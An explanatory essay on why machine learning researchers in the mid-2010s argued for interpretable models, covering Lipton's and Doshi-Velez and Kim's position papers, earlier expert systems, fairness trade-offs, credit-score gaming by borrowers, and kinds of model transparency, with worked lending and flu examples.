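# The case for making machine learning interpretable before its use becomes widespread

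## Opaque models and the researchers who raised the alarm

Machine learning is a way of making a computer program from examples instead of from rules a programmer writes. The result is a model, a function that turns inputs, such as a patient's record, into an output, such as a risk of death. Interpretability is the ability to explain or present such a model in terms a human understands. In the mid-2010s, a group of machine learning researchers argued that people should have this ability before hospitals, lenders, employers and courts came to depend on learned models. They worried that the most accurate models of the time tended to be ones whose workings nobody could follow.

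Two position papers framed the debate. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and tried to separate the reasons for wanting interpretability from the properties that might provide it. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability and proposed ways to test whether a method meets the definition, some with human subjects and some without.

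### How a model is trained and scored

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past loans. Each record lists the borrower's income, debt as a share of income, and number of late payments, along with a label of "repaid" or "defaulted". Supervised learning means fitting a model to labelled records like these so that it can predict the label for a new applicant.

The lender first splits the records at random, perhaps 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. A training algorithm compares the model's predictions on the 8,000 with the true labels and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to reduce the error, usually repeating this many times. The lender holds back the 2,000 test records because a model with enough parameters could memorise its training records and still do badly on new borrowers. If the model labels 1,800 of the 2,000 correctly, its test accuracy is 90%.

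Because the split is random, the test borrowers resemble the training borrowers, and the score estimates how the model would do on more people of the same sort. In deployment, when the model is put to use on real cases, it may be applied to people of a different sort. The score requires only predictions and true labels, so, as Lipton points out, anyone can compute it for any supervised model, regardless of how the model works inside.

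### Linear models, decision trees and neural networks

A linear model gives each input a weight and adds up the results. With invented weights, the lender's model might compute a score s = 1 + 0.02 × income in thousands − 2 × debt ratio − 0.8 × late payments. Logistic regression, a common linear method, then turns the score into a probability of repayment with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). An applicant who earns 40,000, has a debt ratio of 0.5 and has paid late twice gets a score of −0.8, which gives a 31% chance of repaying. With one fewer late payment, the score would be 0 and the chance 50%. A loan officer can check all this with a calculator and can easily see that each late payment lowers the score by 0.8.

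A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether an applicant has paid late more than once and, if so, whether the debt ratio is above 0.4. Each answer leads to another question or to a verdict, and the applicant's path through the tree is also a reason for the verdict.

A neural network consists of layers of small units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function to it, and passes the result to the next layer. For the lender's three inputs, even a modest network with two layers of 100 units each has 10,601 parameters. The lender could print them all out and redo the arithmetic for any applicant, but no parameter stands for late payments the way the 0.8 does in the linear model. The number of late payments feeds into all 100 units of the first layer, those feed into all 100 units of the second, and each unit's effect on the result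 depends on the other units. An extra late payment might get one applicant rejected and hardly affect another, and the lender couldn't tell why from reading the parameters.

Training also determines what the middle units respond to, and nobody chooses this in advance. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems*, the description of a workshop they ran in 2016, Wilson, Kim and Herlands wrote that these learned features were responsible for the recent successes of neural networks in vision, speech and language, but were hard to interpret. A model of this kind is usually called a black box because people can see its outputs but not how it reaches them.

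Simpler models can be easier to interpret, but the difference is easy to overstate. In *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (KDnuggets, 2015), Lipton asked how clear a linear model remains when it has a million inputs and spreads the evidence over all of them. Even a smaller linear model can mislead. One would expect sugar intake to carry a large positive weight in a model that predicts diabetes, but once the inputs include blood glucose, a far better predictor, training shifts the weight there. Trees also become harder to interpret, since matching the accuracy of other methods typically takes hundreds or thousands of them in combination. The linear model is plainly easier to read in the lender's case, which has three inputs, but it is much less clear that this would hold with thousands of overlapping inputs.

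### Why the question became pressing around 2015

The organisers of the 2017 *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) described a trend towards highly non-linear systems, such as deep neural networks and large ensembles of models, which often predicted better than any earlier system. They thought these systems were too opaque to give much comfort to the doctors, judges and executives who had to act on the predictions.

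The other development was the spread of learned models into decisions about people. Lipton listed uses in medicine, approving lines of credit, filtering job applicants, and forecasting crime to guide where police officers went. Courts also used scores that predicted whether defendants would offend again to decide whether to release or detain them. Doshi-Velez and Kim added self-driving cars, and they read a new European Union regulation as requiring, by 2018, explanations for automated decisions that significantly affect people. Their Google Scholar search found more than 20,000 publications related to interpretability in machine learning from the previous five years, but in their view researchers still didn't agree on what interpretability meant or how to measure it.

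Both papers name areas of use, but neither counts how many of the systems in those areas were black boxes. The one commercial example that Lipton describes in any detail was not. FICO, the company behind widely used American credit scores, trained its models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason. So at least part of the alarm was a forecast. Opaque methods had become the accurate ones, which gave institutions that still used simple models a growing reason to switch, and Lipton expected automated decision-making to spread faster as AI improved. This helps explain the timing of the argument, but it also means that the papers' lists of applications are weak evidence that opacity itself had already done harm.

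In the 2015 KDnuggets post, Lipton reported that demands for interpretability generally came from people who had to use the models rather than from those who designed learning algorithms. Medical practitioners in particular were reluctant to defer to machines, which sometimes kept powerful models out of use.

### The older wish for comprehensible machines

Doctors had been making this demand since the 1970s. Researchers at Stanford University were then building MYCIN, a program that helped doctors identify the bacteria behind an infection. It was an expert system, which means that it drew conclusions from if-then rules collected from human specialists. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a revision of a 1977 paper, Scott, Clancey and colleagues showed how a doctor could question it. If the program asked whether a patient had caught the infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY,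 and it would print the rule it was trying to apply. In their example, the rule was that if the organism is a gram-negative rod able to live with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch it in hospital, then there is strong evidence (0.8 on the system's scale of certainty) that it belongs to a particular family of bacteria. Typing HOW brought up the earlier rules or answers behind any of those facts. Darlington (2008) recounts a survey from the same period, which found that explanation was physicians' most important requirement for a computer that gave medical advice.

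MYCIN's explanations were fairly easy to produce because people had written its rules. That ease was no longer guaranteed once programs learned from examples. Donald Michie, who led AI research in Edinburgh for many years, described this change in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985). He had found that experts can put only part of their skill into words, and that the part shrinks as the skill grows more complex. Letting a program work out the rules from cases avoided this problem.

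Machine-learned rules were sometimes both accurate and readable. In a 1970s project, a plant pathologist's rules for diagnosing soybean diseases were right on 83% of 376 new cases, and on 93% after much more work. Rules that a program induced from 307 training cases were right on all but one of the 376, and the pathologist adopted them as reference material in place of the handmade set.

Ross Quinlan's program ID3 learned from 715 positions to judge a chess endgame of rook against knight. It took 34 seconds to produce a decision tree with 177 nodes, which ran five times faster than the best program Quinlan could write by hand but was "completely opaque" to a chess master. The tree was a black box some thirty years before the debate over deep networks, even though people usually consider decision trees easy to read. Michie thought a black box was tolerable in some applications but not in the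 control software of a nuclear power station or in a nuclear warning system. The proposed remedy was to break a large problem into a hierarchy of smaller ones, with a separate rule for each.

Michie later turned the concern into a set of criteria, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, restate:

- A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data.
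- A strong learner does this and also puts what it has learned into explicit symbols, such as logical rules.
- An ultra-strong learner does both and also teaches the result to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied only the data.

Michie published these criteria in 1988. The last, the ultra-strong criterion, is demanding because it requires a system to improve what a person can do. It had little influence for a long time. According to Muggleton and colleagues, definitions of machine learning in the 1990s tended to keep only accuracy because it was easier to measure than comprehensibility, and this favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones. They found no earlier attempt to show that any system met the ultra-strong criterion. In their own trials, participants could not work out a certain relation from examples, but could apply it correctly after reading the definition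 that the program had learned. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends the criterion as a central goal for AI systems that do scientific research.

If that history is right, the researchers of the mid-2010s were bringing back a requirement their field had set aside, and by then its best models were far larger than Quinlan's tree.

### The meetings of 2016 and 2017

Much of the revival took place at two conferences, ICML and the conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS). On 23 June 2016, Been Kim, Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney held the first ICML workshop on human interpretability, in New York. *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Kim, Malioutov and Varshney, 2016) lists 24 papers. Several proposed models made of short rules. Others covered ways to visualise a model or explain its individual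 predictions, and one extracted rules from an ensemble of trees used to read breast scans. The collection also includes Lipton's paper and an early discussion of the European "right to explanation".

The NIPS workshop on interpretable machine learning for complex systems followed in Barcelona on 9 December (NIPS, 2016), organised by Andrew Gordon Wilson, Been Kim and William Herlands. In the invited talk *Why Interpretability*, Finale Doshi-Velez compared the wish for interpretability to a wish for "good predictions", which is reasonable but too vague to act on until somebody specifies a measure of goodness. The talk presented joint work with Kim, and their position paper appeared about two months later.

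Kim, Malioutov and Varshney, joined by Adrian Weller, ran the second ICML workshop on human interpretability in Sydney on 10 August 2017. *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Kim, Malioutov and colleagues, 2017) lists nine papers from it. At the same conference, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) presented a tutorial for newcomers, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, and conceded in its abstract that there was still little consensus on what interpretable machine learning is or how to measure it. The group of people involved was evidently small, since Kim had by then helped to organise or present all four events.

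The largest gathering on the subject in these two years, at least by papers listed, was the NIPS symposium in Long Beach, California, on 7 December 2017. Wilson and Herlands were again among the organisers, with Jason Yosinski, Patrice Simard and Rich Caruana. The proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017), list 25 papers. According to the symposium's announcement, the organisers would also choose topics beforehand for a moderated debate, with speakers arguing each side.

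## Why a good test score is not enough

If the lender's model is right about 90% of its test borrowers, it is fair to ask what more anyone could want from it. The researchers who wanted interpretable models gave broadly the same answer. Neither Lipton nor Doshi-Velez and Kim set it out in steps, but a fair reconstruction would be:

1. A test score measures only what someone has formalised, which means a target to predict, a set of labelled cases and a rule for counting errors.
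2. What people want from a model in deployment often goes beyond this.
3. A person who understands the model can sometimes see where the formal target and the real aim come apart.
4. So where such a gap could do serious harm, people should be able to understand the model before they rely on it.

The first premise is true almost by definition. The second depends on the application, and most of the examples in both papers concern it. The argument relies heavily on the third, which has the least support, since neither paper measures how often a reader of a model finds such a gap. Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also requires that reading the model work better than other remedies, such as rewriting the target or testing on different cases. Doshi-Velez and Kim made the weaker claim that explanations are one of several ways to make the effects of a gap visible.

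### Mismatch and incompleteness

Lipton described a mismatch between the formal objective of supervised learning, which is performance on a test set, and the real consequences of using a model. If people already have the test score and still want an interpretation, they presumably care about something the score leaves out. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because people can also ask for explanations out of distrust of anything new. Lipton acknowledged this and warned against giving up predictive power merely to satisfy an institution's bias against new methods.

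Sometimes the mismatch arises because nobody can write the real aim as a formula. A company that automates hiring wants productive employees, but it also wants its decisions to be ethical and legal, and it can't easily turn ethics into a number for a training algorithm to maximise. In other cases, the data a model meets in deployment differ from its training data, as when an online shop adds new products and its customers' tastes shift. In the 2018 journal version of the paper, Lipton gave the example of an image dataset in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A model trained on it may learn to label every orange object a basketball, which would work on the test images but mislabel a pumpkin.

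Doshi-Velez and Kim called the problem incompleteness, which produces a bias that nobody has quantified. They distinguished it from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's location, for example, is uncertain, but engineers can calculate how far off it may be and allow for that.

The lender's model shows the difference. A score of 90% on 2,000 test records has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, so the true accuracy on similar borrowers probably lies between 88.7% and 91.3%. Four times as many test records would halve that range. But suppose every record comes from someone a loan officer had already approved, and the lender now wants to use the model on all applicants. No calculation on the existing records can show how accurate the model will be for the kind of applicants loan officers used to turn away. More records of the same kind would only make the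 estimate more precise for the kind of applicants they approved.

In their 2017 tutorial, Kim and Doshi-Velez called this underspecification and said that more data or a cleverer algorithm wouldn't help. That seems slightly too strong. The lender could learn a good deal by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and seeing who repays. New kinds of data can close some gaps, but someone has to notice the gap first.

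### Two lists of goals

Both papers listed the purposes for which people want interpretability. The lists overlap, but not completely.

| What people want | Lipton | Doshi-Velez and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| To learn about the world | Causality | Scientific understanding |
| To cope with conditions outside the test | Transferability | Safety |
| To treat people fairly | Fair and ethical decisions | Ethics |
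| To aim at the right target | Runs through the whole list | Mismatched objectives |
| To balance aims that conflict | Not listed | Multi-objective trade-offs |
| To help a person decide | Informativeness | Not listed as a scenario |
| To rely on the model with confidence | Trust | Not listed as a scenario |

The lists differ partly because they sort different things. Lipton listed what people hope to get from interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed situations in which the problem is incompletely stated, and they treated trust, causality and usability as separate properties that interpretability can help people check. They counted a mismatched objective as one of five scenarios, whereas Lipton treated it as the reason for the whole list. The Kim and Doshi-Velez tutorial added debugging, where people want to know why a system fails so they can fix it.

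### Learning about the world

Supervised learning rewards a model for finding associations, whatever produces them. Lipton's examples were simple regressions that link smoking to lung cancer, or the drug thalidomide to birth defects. A reader can get a hypothesis from such a model, but scientists still have to test it, because an unobserved factor could be responsible for both things. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the difficulty was more general. In their view, nobody can fully state what knowledge is, so nobody can train a model to maximise it, and the best people can do is ask for explanations that they can turn into knowledge. They also described an automotive engineer who studies engine data to build a better car and has little interest in predicting engine failures as such.

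The organisers of the workshops had similar hopes. Wilson and colleagues imagined a complex model that predicts crime over long periods. They suggested that researchers could interpret its structure to learn about the processes behind crime and help governments develop better policy. If the model predicted well because it captured how the geometry of past clusters affects later crimes, researchers could also use that to design better models. The announcement of the December 2017 NIPS symposium repeated the example almost unchanged.

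Crime data are a risky example. Lipton noted that one might trust a crime forecast to be accurate but not to account for racial bias in its training data, or for its own role in sending ever more police to the same neighbourhoods. A researcher who read the model without knowing how the police had gathered the data could easily mistake a pattern of policing for a pattern of crime. For this goal, interpretability provides leads whose quality depends on what the reader already knows about the data.

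### Conditions outside the test

Safety is a more direct reason to look inside a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that for a complex task, such as driving, nobody can list every scenario in which the system might fail, and checking every possible input would take too long. The organisers of the 2017 symposium likewise argued that black-box models would not be enough to make self-driving cars safe, because people need ways to understand their "rare but costly mistakes".

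Testing can easily miss rare mistakes. For example, if a car made a fatal mistake once in every 100 million kilometres on average, a test drive of 1 million kilometres would have a 99% chance of showing none. To be 95% confident that the true rate was no worse than that, the engineers would need to drive about 300 million kilometres without a fatal mistake. Understanding the car's model might reveal the flaw sooner, but it might not. Kim and Doshi-Velez said that interpretability can help to expose safety problems but is not the same as safety.

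Lipton used "transferability" to mean a model's ability to cope with unfamiliar conditions. One example is a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. Lipton also described image classifiers that do well on ordinary test images but mislabel an image after someone makes changes too slight for a person to see. These classifiers' test scores are accurate for ordinary images but don't measure performance when someone is trying to cause mistakes.

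### Credit scores that applicants can game

Borrowers are a milder kind of opponent. Lipton pointed out that they can improve several of the inputs to a FICO score at will. Someone who owes 4,000 on cards with a combined limit of 10,000 is using 40% of the available credit. If the bank raises the limit to 16,000 and the person's spending stays the same, the figure falls to 25%. Opening new accounts can also help. FICO and the credit bureau Experian acknowledged that people can manipulate their ratings and suggested guides to doing so.

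Whether this makes the score less accurate depends on whether the person also becomes a better borrower. Lipton originally wrote that these tactics do not fundamentally change the ability to repay, but changed this in the 2018 version to say that they "may" change it, which nearly reverses the point.

The evidence on one tactic supports the original wording. An American cardholder can add an authorised user, who may use the account without being liable for the debt, and the account's whole history then appears on that person's credit record. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) described companies that had emerged from 2007 to sell authorised-user status to strangers. The buyers received neither a card nor the account number, so they were paying only for the history. The three economists, who worked at the US Federal Reserve, simulated adding an old, well-paid account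 to people's files, using a scoring model that Federal Reserve staff had built from about 300,000 credit records. Scores could rise substantially, particularly for people with short or sparse credit histories.

FICO reported less alarming results from its simulations, in which the tactic rarely raised low scores into the 700s quickly. The company was describing testimony it gave against a firm that sold the service, and it had a reason to defend its product. Still, both results can be true, because a short credit history is not the same as a bad one. FICO also changed its scoring model to make the tactic less effective.

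A later study of 16 years of credit records, by researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin-Madison, examined young adults who had inherited credit histories as authorised users on relatives' cards (Money, 2026). Their scores were about 30 points higher than those of others their age. They were also 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall seriously behind on payments than people who had reached the same scores by themselves. The scores understated their risk, even though many of them were probably not trying to game the system.

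This example fits poorly with the third premise, because FICO had chosen a readable kind of model and people gamed the score anyway. A readable model might help its owner spot inputs that applicants can change without becoming safer borrowers, but it helps applicants spot them too. Kim and Doshi-Velez listed the need to prevent gaming as one reason people might not want interpretability.

A credit score can also affect the outcome it predicts. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, used a rule that counts several credit inquiries as one if they fall within 14 days. Borrowers just inside and just outside the cut-off should be similar, except that those outside have an extra counted inquiry, which lowers their score by five points on average. Among people with earlier negative marks, this raised the two-year default rate by 3.2 percentage points. It made no difference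 to people with clean records. For the group with earlier marks, Duarte and Fonseca attributed at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default to the scores' own effect on default.

Duarte and Fonseca also showed that the scorer's incentive depends on how people measure success. A scorer who wants accurate forecasts has reason to limit the defaults that low scores cause, but one who wants to separate defaulters from non-defaulters as sharply as possible does not, because each such default makes the separation look better. This is a clear case of a good measured result hiding a real harm. However, they found the harm with a natural experiment, and reading the scoring formula would not have revealed it, so their study supports the first two premises but not the third.

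### Fairness and conflicting aims

Lipton asked how anyone could be sure that predictions of reoffending do not discriminate by race, and noted that accuracy offers little assurance. Suppose the lender's model makes 200 errors on its 2,000 test borrowers. Its accuracy is 90% whether those errors are spread evenly or all fall within one group of 400 people, in which case the model is wrong about half the group.

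The lender could discover this without inspecting the model, by computing the accuracy for each group, but only for groups somebody has thought to check. Doshi-Velez and Kim gave the example of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Nobody intended them to have a gender bias, and people noticed it only after the fact. The case for interpretability is stronger here, because a person reading a model may find a problem they weren't looking for.

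*On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that an interpretable model shows exactly how it uses seemingly harmless inputs, but that this is not enough to certify the model as fair. This information instead gives people an argument for or against trusting the model.

Researchers have turned parts of fairness and privacy into exact definitions. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged that rigorous work on both has since flourished without needing interpretability. One definition in the work they cite, equality of opportunity, requires a lender to approve the same share of good borrowers in every group. Anyone with the predictions and repayment records can check that by counting. The Kim and Doshi-Velez tutorial concluded that once people have formalised a goal, they may not need interpretability for it. Lipton agreed that if people could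 write their real aims as simple functions, they would put them into the training objective and consider the problem solved. Lipton's original paper recommended work in this direction, such as cost-sensitive learning, which penalises some errors more heavily than others.

Maya Krishnan went further, in an argument that Andrea Pederferri summarises in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. She argues that people mostly propose interpretability as a means to something else, such as fairness or privacy, so they should concentrate on those goals directly and use whatever tools serve them. This seems right when the goal has a good definition, but otherwise people still face the problem that Doshi-Velez and Kim started from.

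Exact definitions can also conflict. Equalised odds is a stricter rule than equality of opportunity. It requires the same approval rate across groups among people who will repay, and also among people who will default. Predictive parity requires that the same share of approved borrowers repay in each group. Suppose 80% of group A and 50% of group B would repay, and in both groups the lender approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default. Equalised odds holds, but predictive parity fails. Out of every 100 people in group A, the lender approves 72 who repay and 4 who default, so 95% of approved borrowers repay. In group B, it approves 45 who repay and 10 who default, so only 82% repay.

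Grote and Buchholz describe the widely accepted view, from 2016 work by Kleinberg and colleagues, that a model cannot satisfy both rules at once. They also report Beigang's 2023 argument that causal methods can modify the two rules to make them compatible. If Beigang is wrong, somebody has to choose between the rules, and understanding the model would help with that choice but not settle it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim listed trade-offs between objectives as an example of this kind of difficulty. Privacy, for example, can compete with the quality of predictions. Even when people have fully specified both aims, they may not know exactly how much of one they lose by gaining some of the other, and may have to decide case by case. The Kim and Doshi-Velez tutorial gave the example of depression drugs, which may all work but have different side effects, so the choice depends on which side effects the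 patient is willing to risk.

A mismatched objective is a simpler problem, since the target is wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim described a clinical system that picks the best treatment for controlling cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking it. An explanation might show a doctor that the system ignores adherence. The obvious fix is then to add adherence to the objective, if there is data on it.

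### Trust

People who call for interpretability very often mention trust. *Trust in AI* (2022) collects examples from research papers, a journal editorial and Google's guidance on good practice. It disputes all of them, arguing that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust.

Whether trust in a model requires interpretability depends on what trust means. Lipton observed that if trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. Trust might instead mean feeling at ease with a model one understands, even when the understanding has no other use. Or it might mean confidence that the model will serve the real aims and not just the formal ones, in which case the mismatch between the two matters again.

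Lipton also considered trust as a willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Handing over control has no expected downside if the model fails only where people fail too, but human supervision may always be worth keeping if the model fails on cases that people find easy. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't obviously call for interpretability, since a lender could have its loan officers judge the 2,000 test cases and compare their mistakes with the model's.

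The organisers of the 2017 ICML workshop thought it imperative to develop models that were both interpretable and accurate, so that decision makers would adopt the predictions, trust them and use them safely. Adoption and safety can conflict, because an explanation that persuades a doctor to use a bad model increases adoption but reduces safety.

Kim, one of those organisers, later rejected trust as the aim. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019), Kim said that people are gullible and fairly easy to fool into trusting something, and that the purpose of interpretability is instead to tell them when a system is not safe to use. In Kim's example, doctors suspect that a cancer model is responding to a bluish tint in some of the images. If a test confirms that the tint affects the model's predictions, they have found a fault. This goal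 is much easier to defend, because an explanation can count as a success when it makes people trust the model less. The argument then depends on whether explanations expose faults, which experiments can check.

### Different people, different needs

Even a clear goal is the goal of particular people. Researchers at the time often justified their work by saying that a doctor would not accept a diagnosis from a neural network without an explanation. Lipton (2017) replied in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* that few of them had asked doctors, or anyone else affected, what exactly they would not accept and what they wanted instead.

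People might demand something that no explanation could provide. For instance, if they insisted that whoever decides on loans must understand what a loan is, no method of interpretation could make a supervised model acceptable, because the model has no such understanding. Lipton also thought that people blamed neural networks for faults that simpler methods share. A linear model can also rely on a spurious correlation, and it does not account for what humans consider fair.

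Lipton had already described informativeness, one thing that a decision maker might want. In Lipton's example, a doctoral student asks an adviser where to submit a paper, and the adviser only names a conference. The answer may be excellent, but the student can't combine it with what they already know. Lipton also suggested that a diagnostic model could help a doctor by pointing to similar past cases, even if this revealed nothing about how the model works.

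Doshi-Velez and Kim expected the kind of explanation people need to vary with the task and the person. Someone making a decision at a patient's bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have hours or days. A clinician might prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know, and a hospital ethicist might care mainly about whether the decisions are ethical. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed these ideas as hypotheses to test in experiments.

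The criticism seems to have remained valid. In *Moving from Mythos to Diagnostics*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) found that researchers still developed methods for narrow technical objectives while making broad and often vague claims about their use. Some later work is more specific. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) names two goals in medicine that opacity could undermine: making sure that a model works outside the setting where it was developed, and getting the best decisions from clinicians and machines together. A hospital could check its progress toward either goal, which is hard to do with a general demand for trust.

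### When its advocates thought interpretability unnecessary

Doshi-Velez and Kim did not think every system needed to be interpretable. They exempted a system if unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem well enough, and validated the system enough in real use, to trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples were ad servers, the sorting of mail by postal code, and aircraft collision avoidance. All three work without human intervention, but automation alone can't justify the exemption, since a lender could automate its decisions just as fully.

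Ads presumably meet the condition about consequences, but a mistake in collision avoidance could kill hundreds of people, so it must qualify through study and validation. This is a considerable concession, because it means that a long enough record in real use can replace understanding even where lives are at stake. On this view, the lender, the hospital and the court lack that record.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues forcefully for interpretable models, but mainly for high-stakes decisions and for finding out what has gone wrong with a model. Any application can go wrong, as Peng (2017) had noted in *When do we need interpretability?*, a response to Doshi-Velez and Kim. Nobody needs to know how Netflix chooses a film to recommend if the viewer likes it, but when the system fails, someone has to find the part that needs fixing. Peng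 expected the line between applications that need interpretability and those that don't to fade, much as scientists had gradually stopped distinguishing between studies that needed to be reproducible and those that didn't. That forecast rests on an analogy, and it doesn't show that an ad server needs the same scrutiny as a model that helps to decide who goes to prison. It does suggest that a system's exemption from interpretability should end when it starts to fail or when people put it to a more serious use.

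## What "interpretable" was taken to mean

The argument about test scores depends on people understanding a model, but the researchers who made the argument meant several things by "understanding", so a model could be easy to understand in one sense and hard in another.

Doshi-Velez and Kim adapted a dictionary definition to define interpretability as the ability to explain a model or present it in terms a human understands. This covers a model that people can read, a chart of what a model has learned, and a sentence that justifies one decision. But it leaves "explain" undefined, and they admitted that nobody had a formal definition of explanation.

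Doshi-Velez and Kim found that researchers usually judged interpretability in one of two ways. Some reasoned that a system must be interpretable if it proved useful in an application. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models, in which most weights are zero, and then looked for the best model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both approaches relied on a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They considered this reasonable up to a point, since humans are the right judges of what humans can understand, but it leaves many comparisons undecided, such as whether a model that uses only five inputs is more interpretable than one that compares each case with only five typical examples.

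They also distinguished global interpretability, which means knowing what patterns a model uses in general, from local interpretability, which means knowing the reasons for one decision. A lender checking its model for bias needs the global kind, while a rejected applicant probably wants the reasons for the rejection.

### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton divided the field into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from the model. Lipton split transparency into three properties, one each for the whole model, its parts, and the algorithm that trained it.

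A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. This fits the common view that simple models are interpretable, but Lipton noted that simulatability could refer either to the size of the model or to the work needed for one prediction.

Suppose the lender grows a full decision tree of depth 20. Each level of questions doubles the number of branches, so the tree has 2^20 = 1,048,576 leaves, each with a verdict, and 1,048,575 questions above them. At five seconds a question, a loan officer could work through the 20 questions that apply to any one applicant in under two minutes, but would need about 1,456 hours, or 182 eight-hour working days, to read the whole tree. The tree therefore passes the test based on one prediction but not the one based on size.

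The lender's neural network has 10,601 parameters, about a hundredth of the tree's size. However, it uses nearly all of them for every applicant, and a single prediction takes 10,400 multiplications. The tree is therefore simpler when measured by the work for each prediction, even though it is the larger model.

Lipton accepted that "reasonable time" is subjective, but argued that human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. That range could still cover both the tree's 20 comparisons and the network's 10,400 multiplications, which are less than three orders of magnitude apart. Even so, Lipton seems right to conclude that no class of model is interpretable by nature, and that a big enough linear model, list of rules or decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

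Being able to work through a model doesn't guarantee understanding it, either. A chess master found Quinlan's chess tree opaque even though it had only 177 nodes. In The Gradient's *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Owen Shen describes nearly the opposite case, a nearest-neighbour method, which stores its entire dataset and gives each new case the label of the closest stored cases. The dataset could contain billions of points, too many for anyone to read, but anyone can understand the method and see which cases determined a label.

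### Parts with a plain meaning

Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. For example, a question in a medical decision tree might be whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. A model is not decomposable if its inputs are anonymous or complicated combinations of other measurements.

Using inputs that are easy to describe can reduce accuracy. Shen trained decision trees to recognise handwritten digits from five simple features, including the image's average brightness, its width and the number of corners in its outline. A tree of depth 3 classified 33% of the training images correctly, and a tree of depth 10 about 50%. A tree of depth 3 that used the raw pixels also reached 50%, but it wasn't clear why it used those particular pixels. The five features were crude, so better ones might have matched the accuracy of the raw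 pixels.

Shen also trained a linear model on the pixels. Its weights meant little individually, but they formed a rough picture of the digit when Shen arranged them in the shape of the image. A model can therefore be understandable as a whole even when its parts are not.

Even when every input is plain, a weight can easily mislead. Lipton pointed out that the weight for vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Some invented figures show how this happens:

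| | Vaccinated | Of these, caught flu | Unvaccinated | Of these, caught flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old people | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Young people | 200 | 2 (1%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 82 (8.2%) | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) |

In both age groups, vaccinated people caught flu half as often as unvaccinated people. They did worse overall because most of them were old, and old people in this example catch flu much more often. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

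Suppose someone fits a linear model to these 2,000 people by least squares, with vaccination as the only input. The weight on vaccination is +2.6 percentage points, the difference between 8.2% and 5.6%. If they add age as a second input, the weight becomes −5.5 points. Both weights correctly describe what their models compute. But it would be a mistake to read the +2.6 as the effect of the vaccine, and a reader can't tell from the first model that age is missing.

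The −5.5 is the average of a 10-point reduction among the old and a 1-point reduction among the young, so it describes neither group. Under decomposability, each weight has meaning only in relation to the other inputs and the form of the model, and a reader has to know something about flu to see what is wrong.

### Knowing how training will behave

Lipton's third property, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians understand how the error changes with the parameters and can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. (With ordinary least squares, this requires that no input is a linear combination of the others, but a standard penalty on large weights removes this requirement.) Such a proof is useful if a system has to retrain itself automatically on new data. Lipton noted that modern deep learning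 had no comparable guarantee and that nobody understood why its training methods worked so well.

This property has little to do with whether anyone can understand the resulting model. Least squares reaches a unique solution for the flu data with or without age, and the proof of this doesn't show which of the two models is misleading. Lipton also observed that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

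### Explanations after the fact

People are interpretable, if at all, because they can give reasons for what they have done. Lipton compared this to post-hoc explanation and warned that people may decide by one process and explain by another. An advantage of post-hoc explanation, of which Lipton described four kinds, is that researchers can apply it to an opaque model without giving up accuracy.

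In text explanations, one model makes the decisions and another learns to put reasons into words. In one system Lipton discussed, researchers trained the second model to reproduce explanations given by human players of a game. Its explanations could sound plausible without describing why the first model acted as it did.

Visualisation is meant to show what a model has learned. Google researchers altered an image step by step to activate chosen units in an image classifier more strongly. Dog faces appeared across the image, probably because the training images included so many animals. Other researchers started from random pixels and adjusted them until they produced the same activity in a network's sixth layer as a particular photograph. The result closely resembled the photograph, which showed that the layer retained much of the original information.

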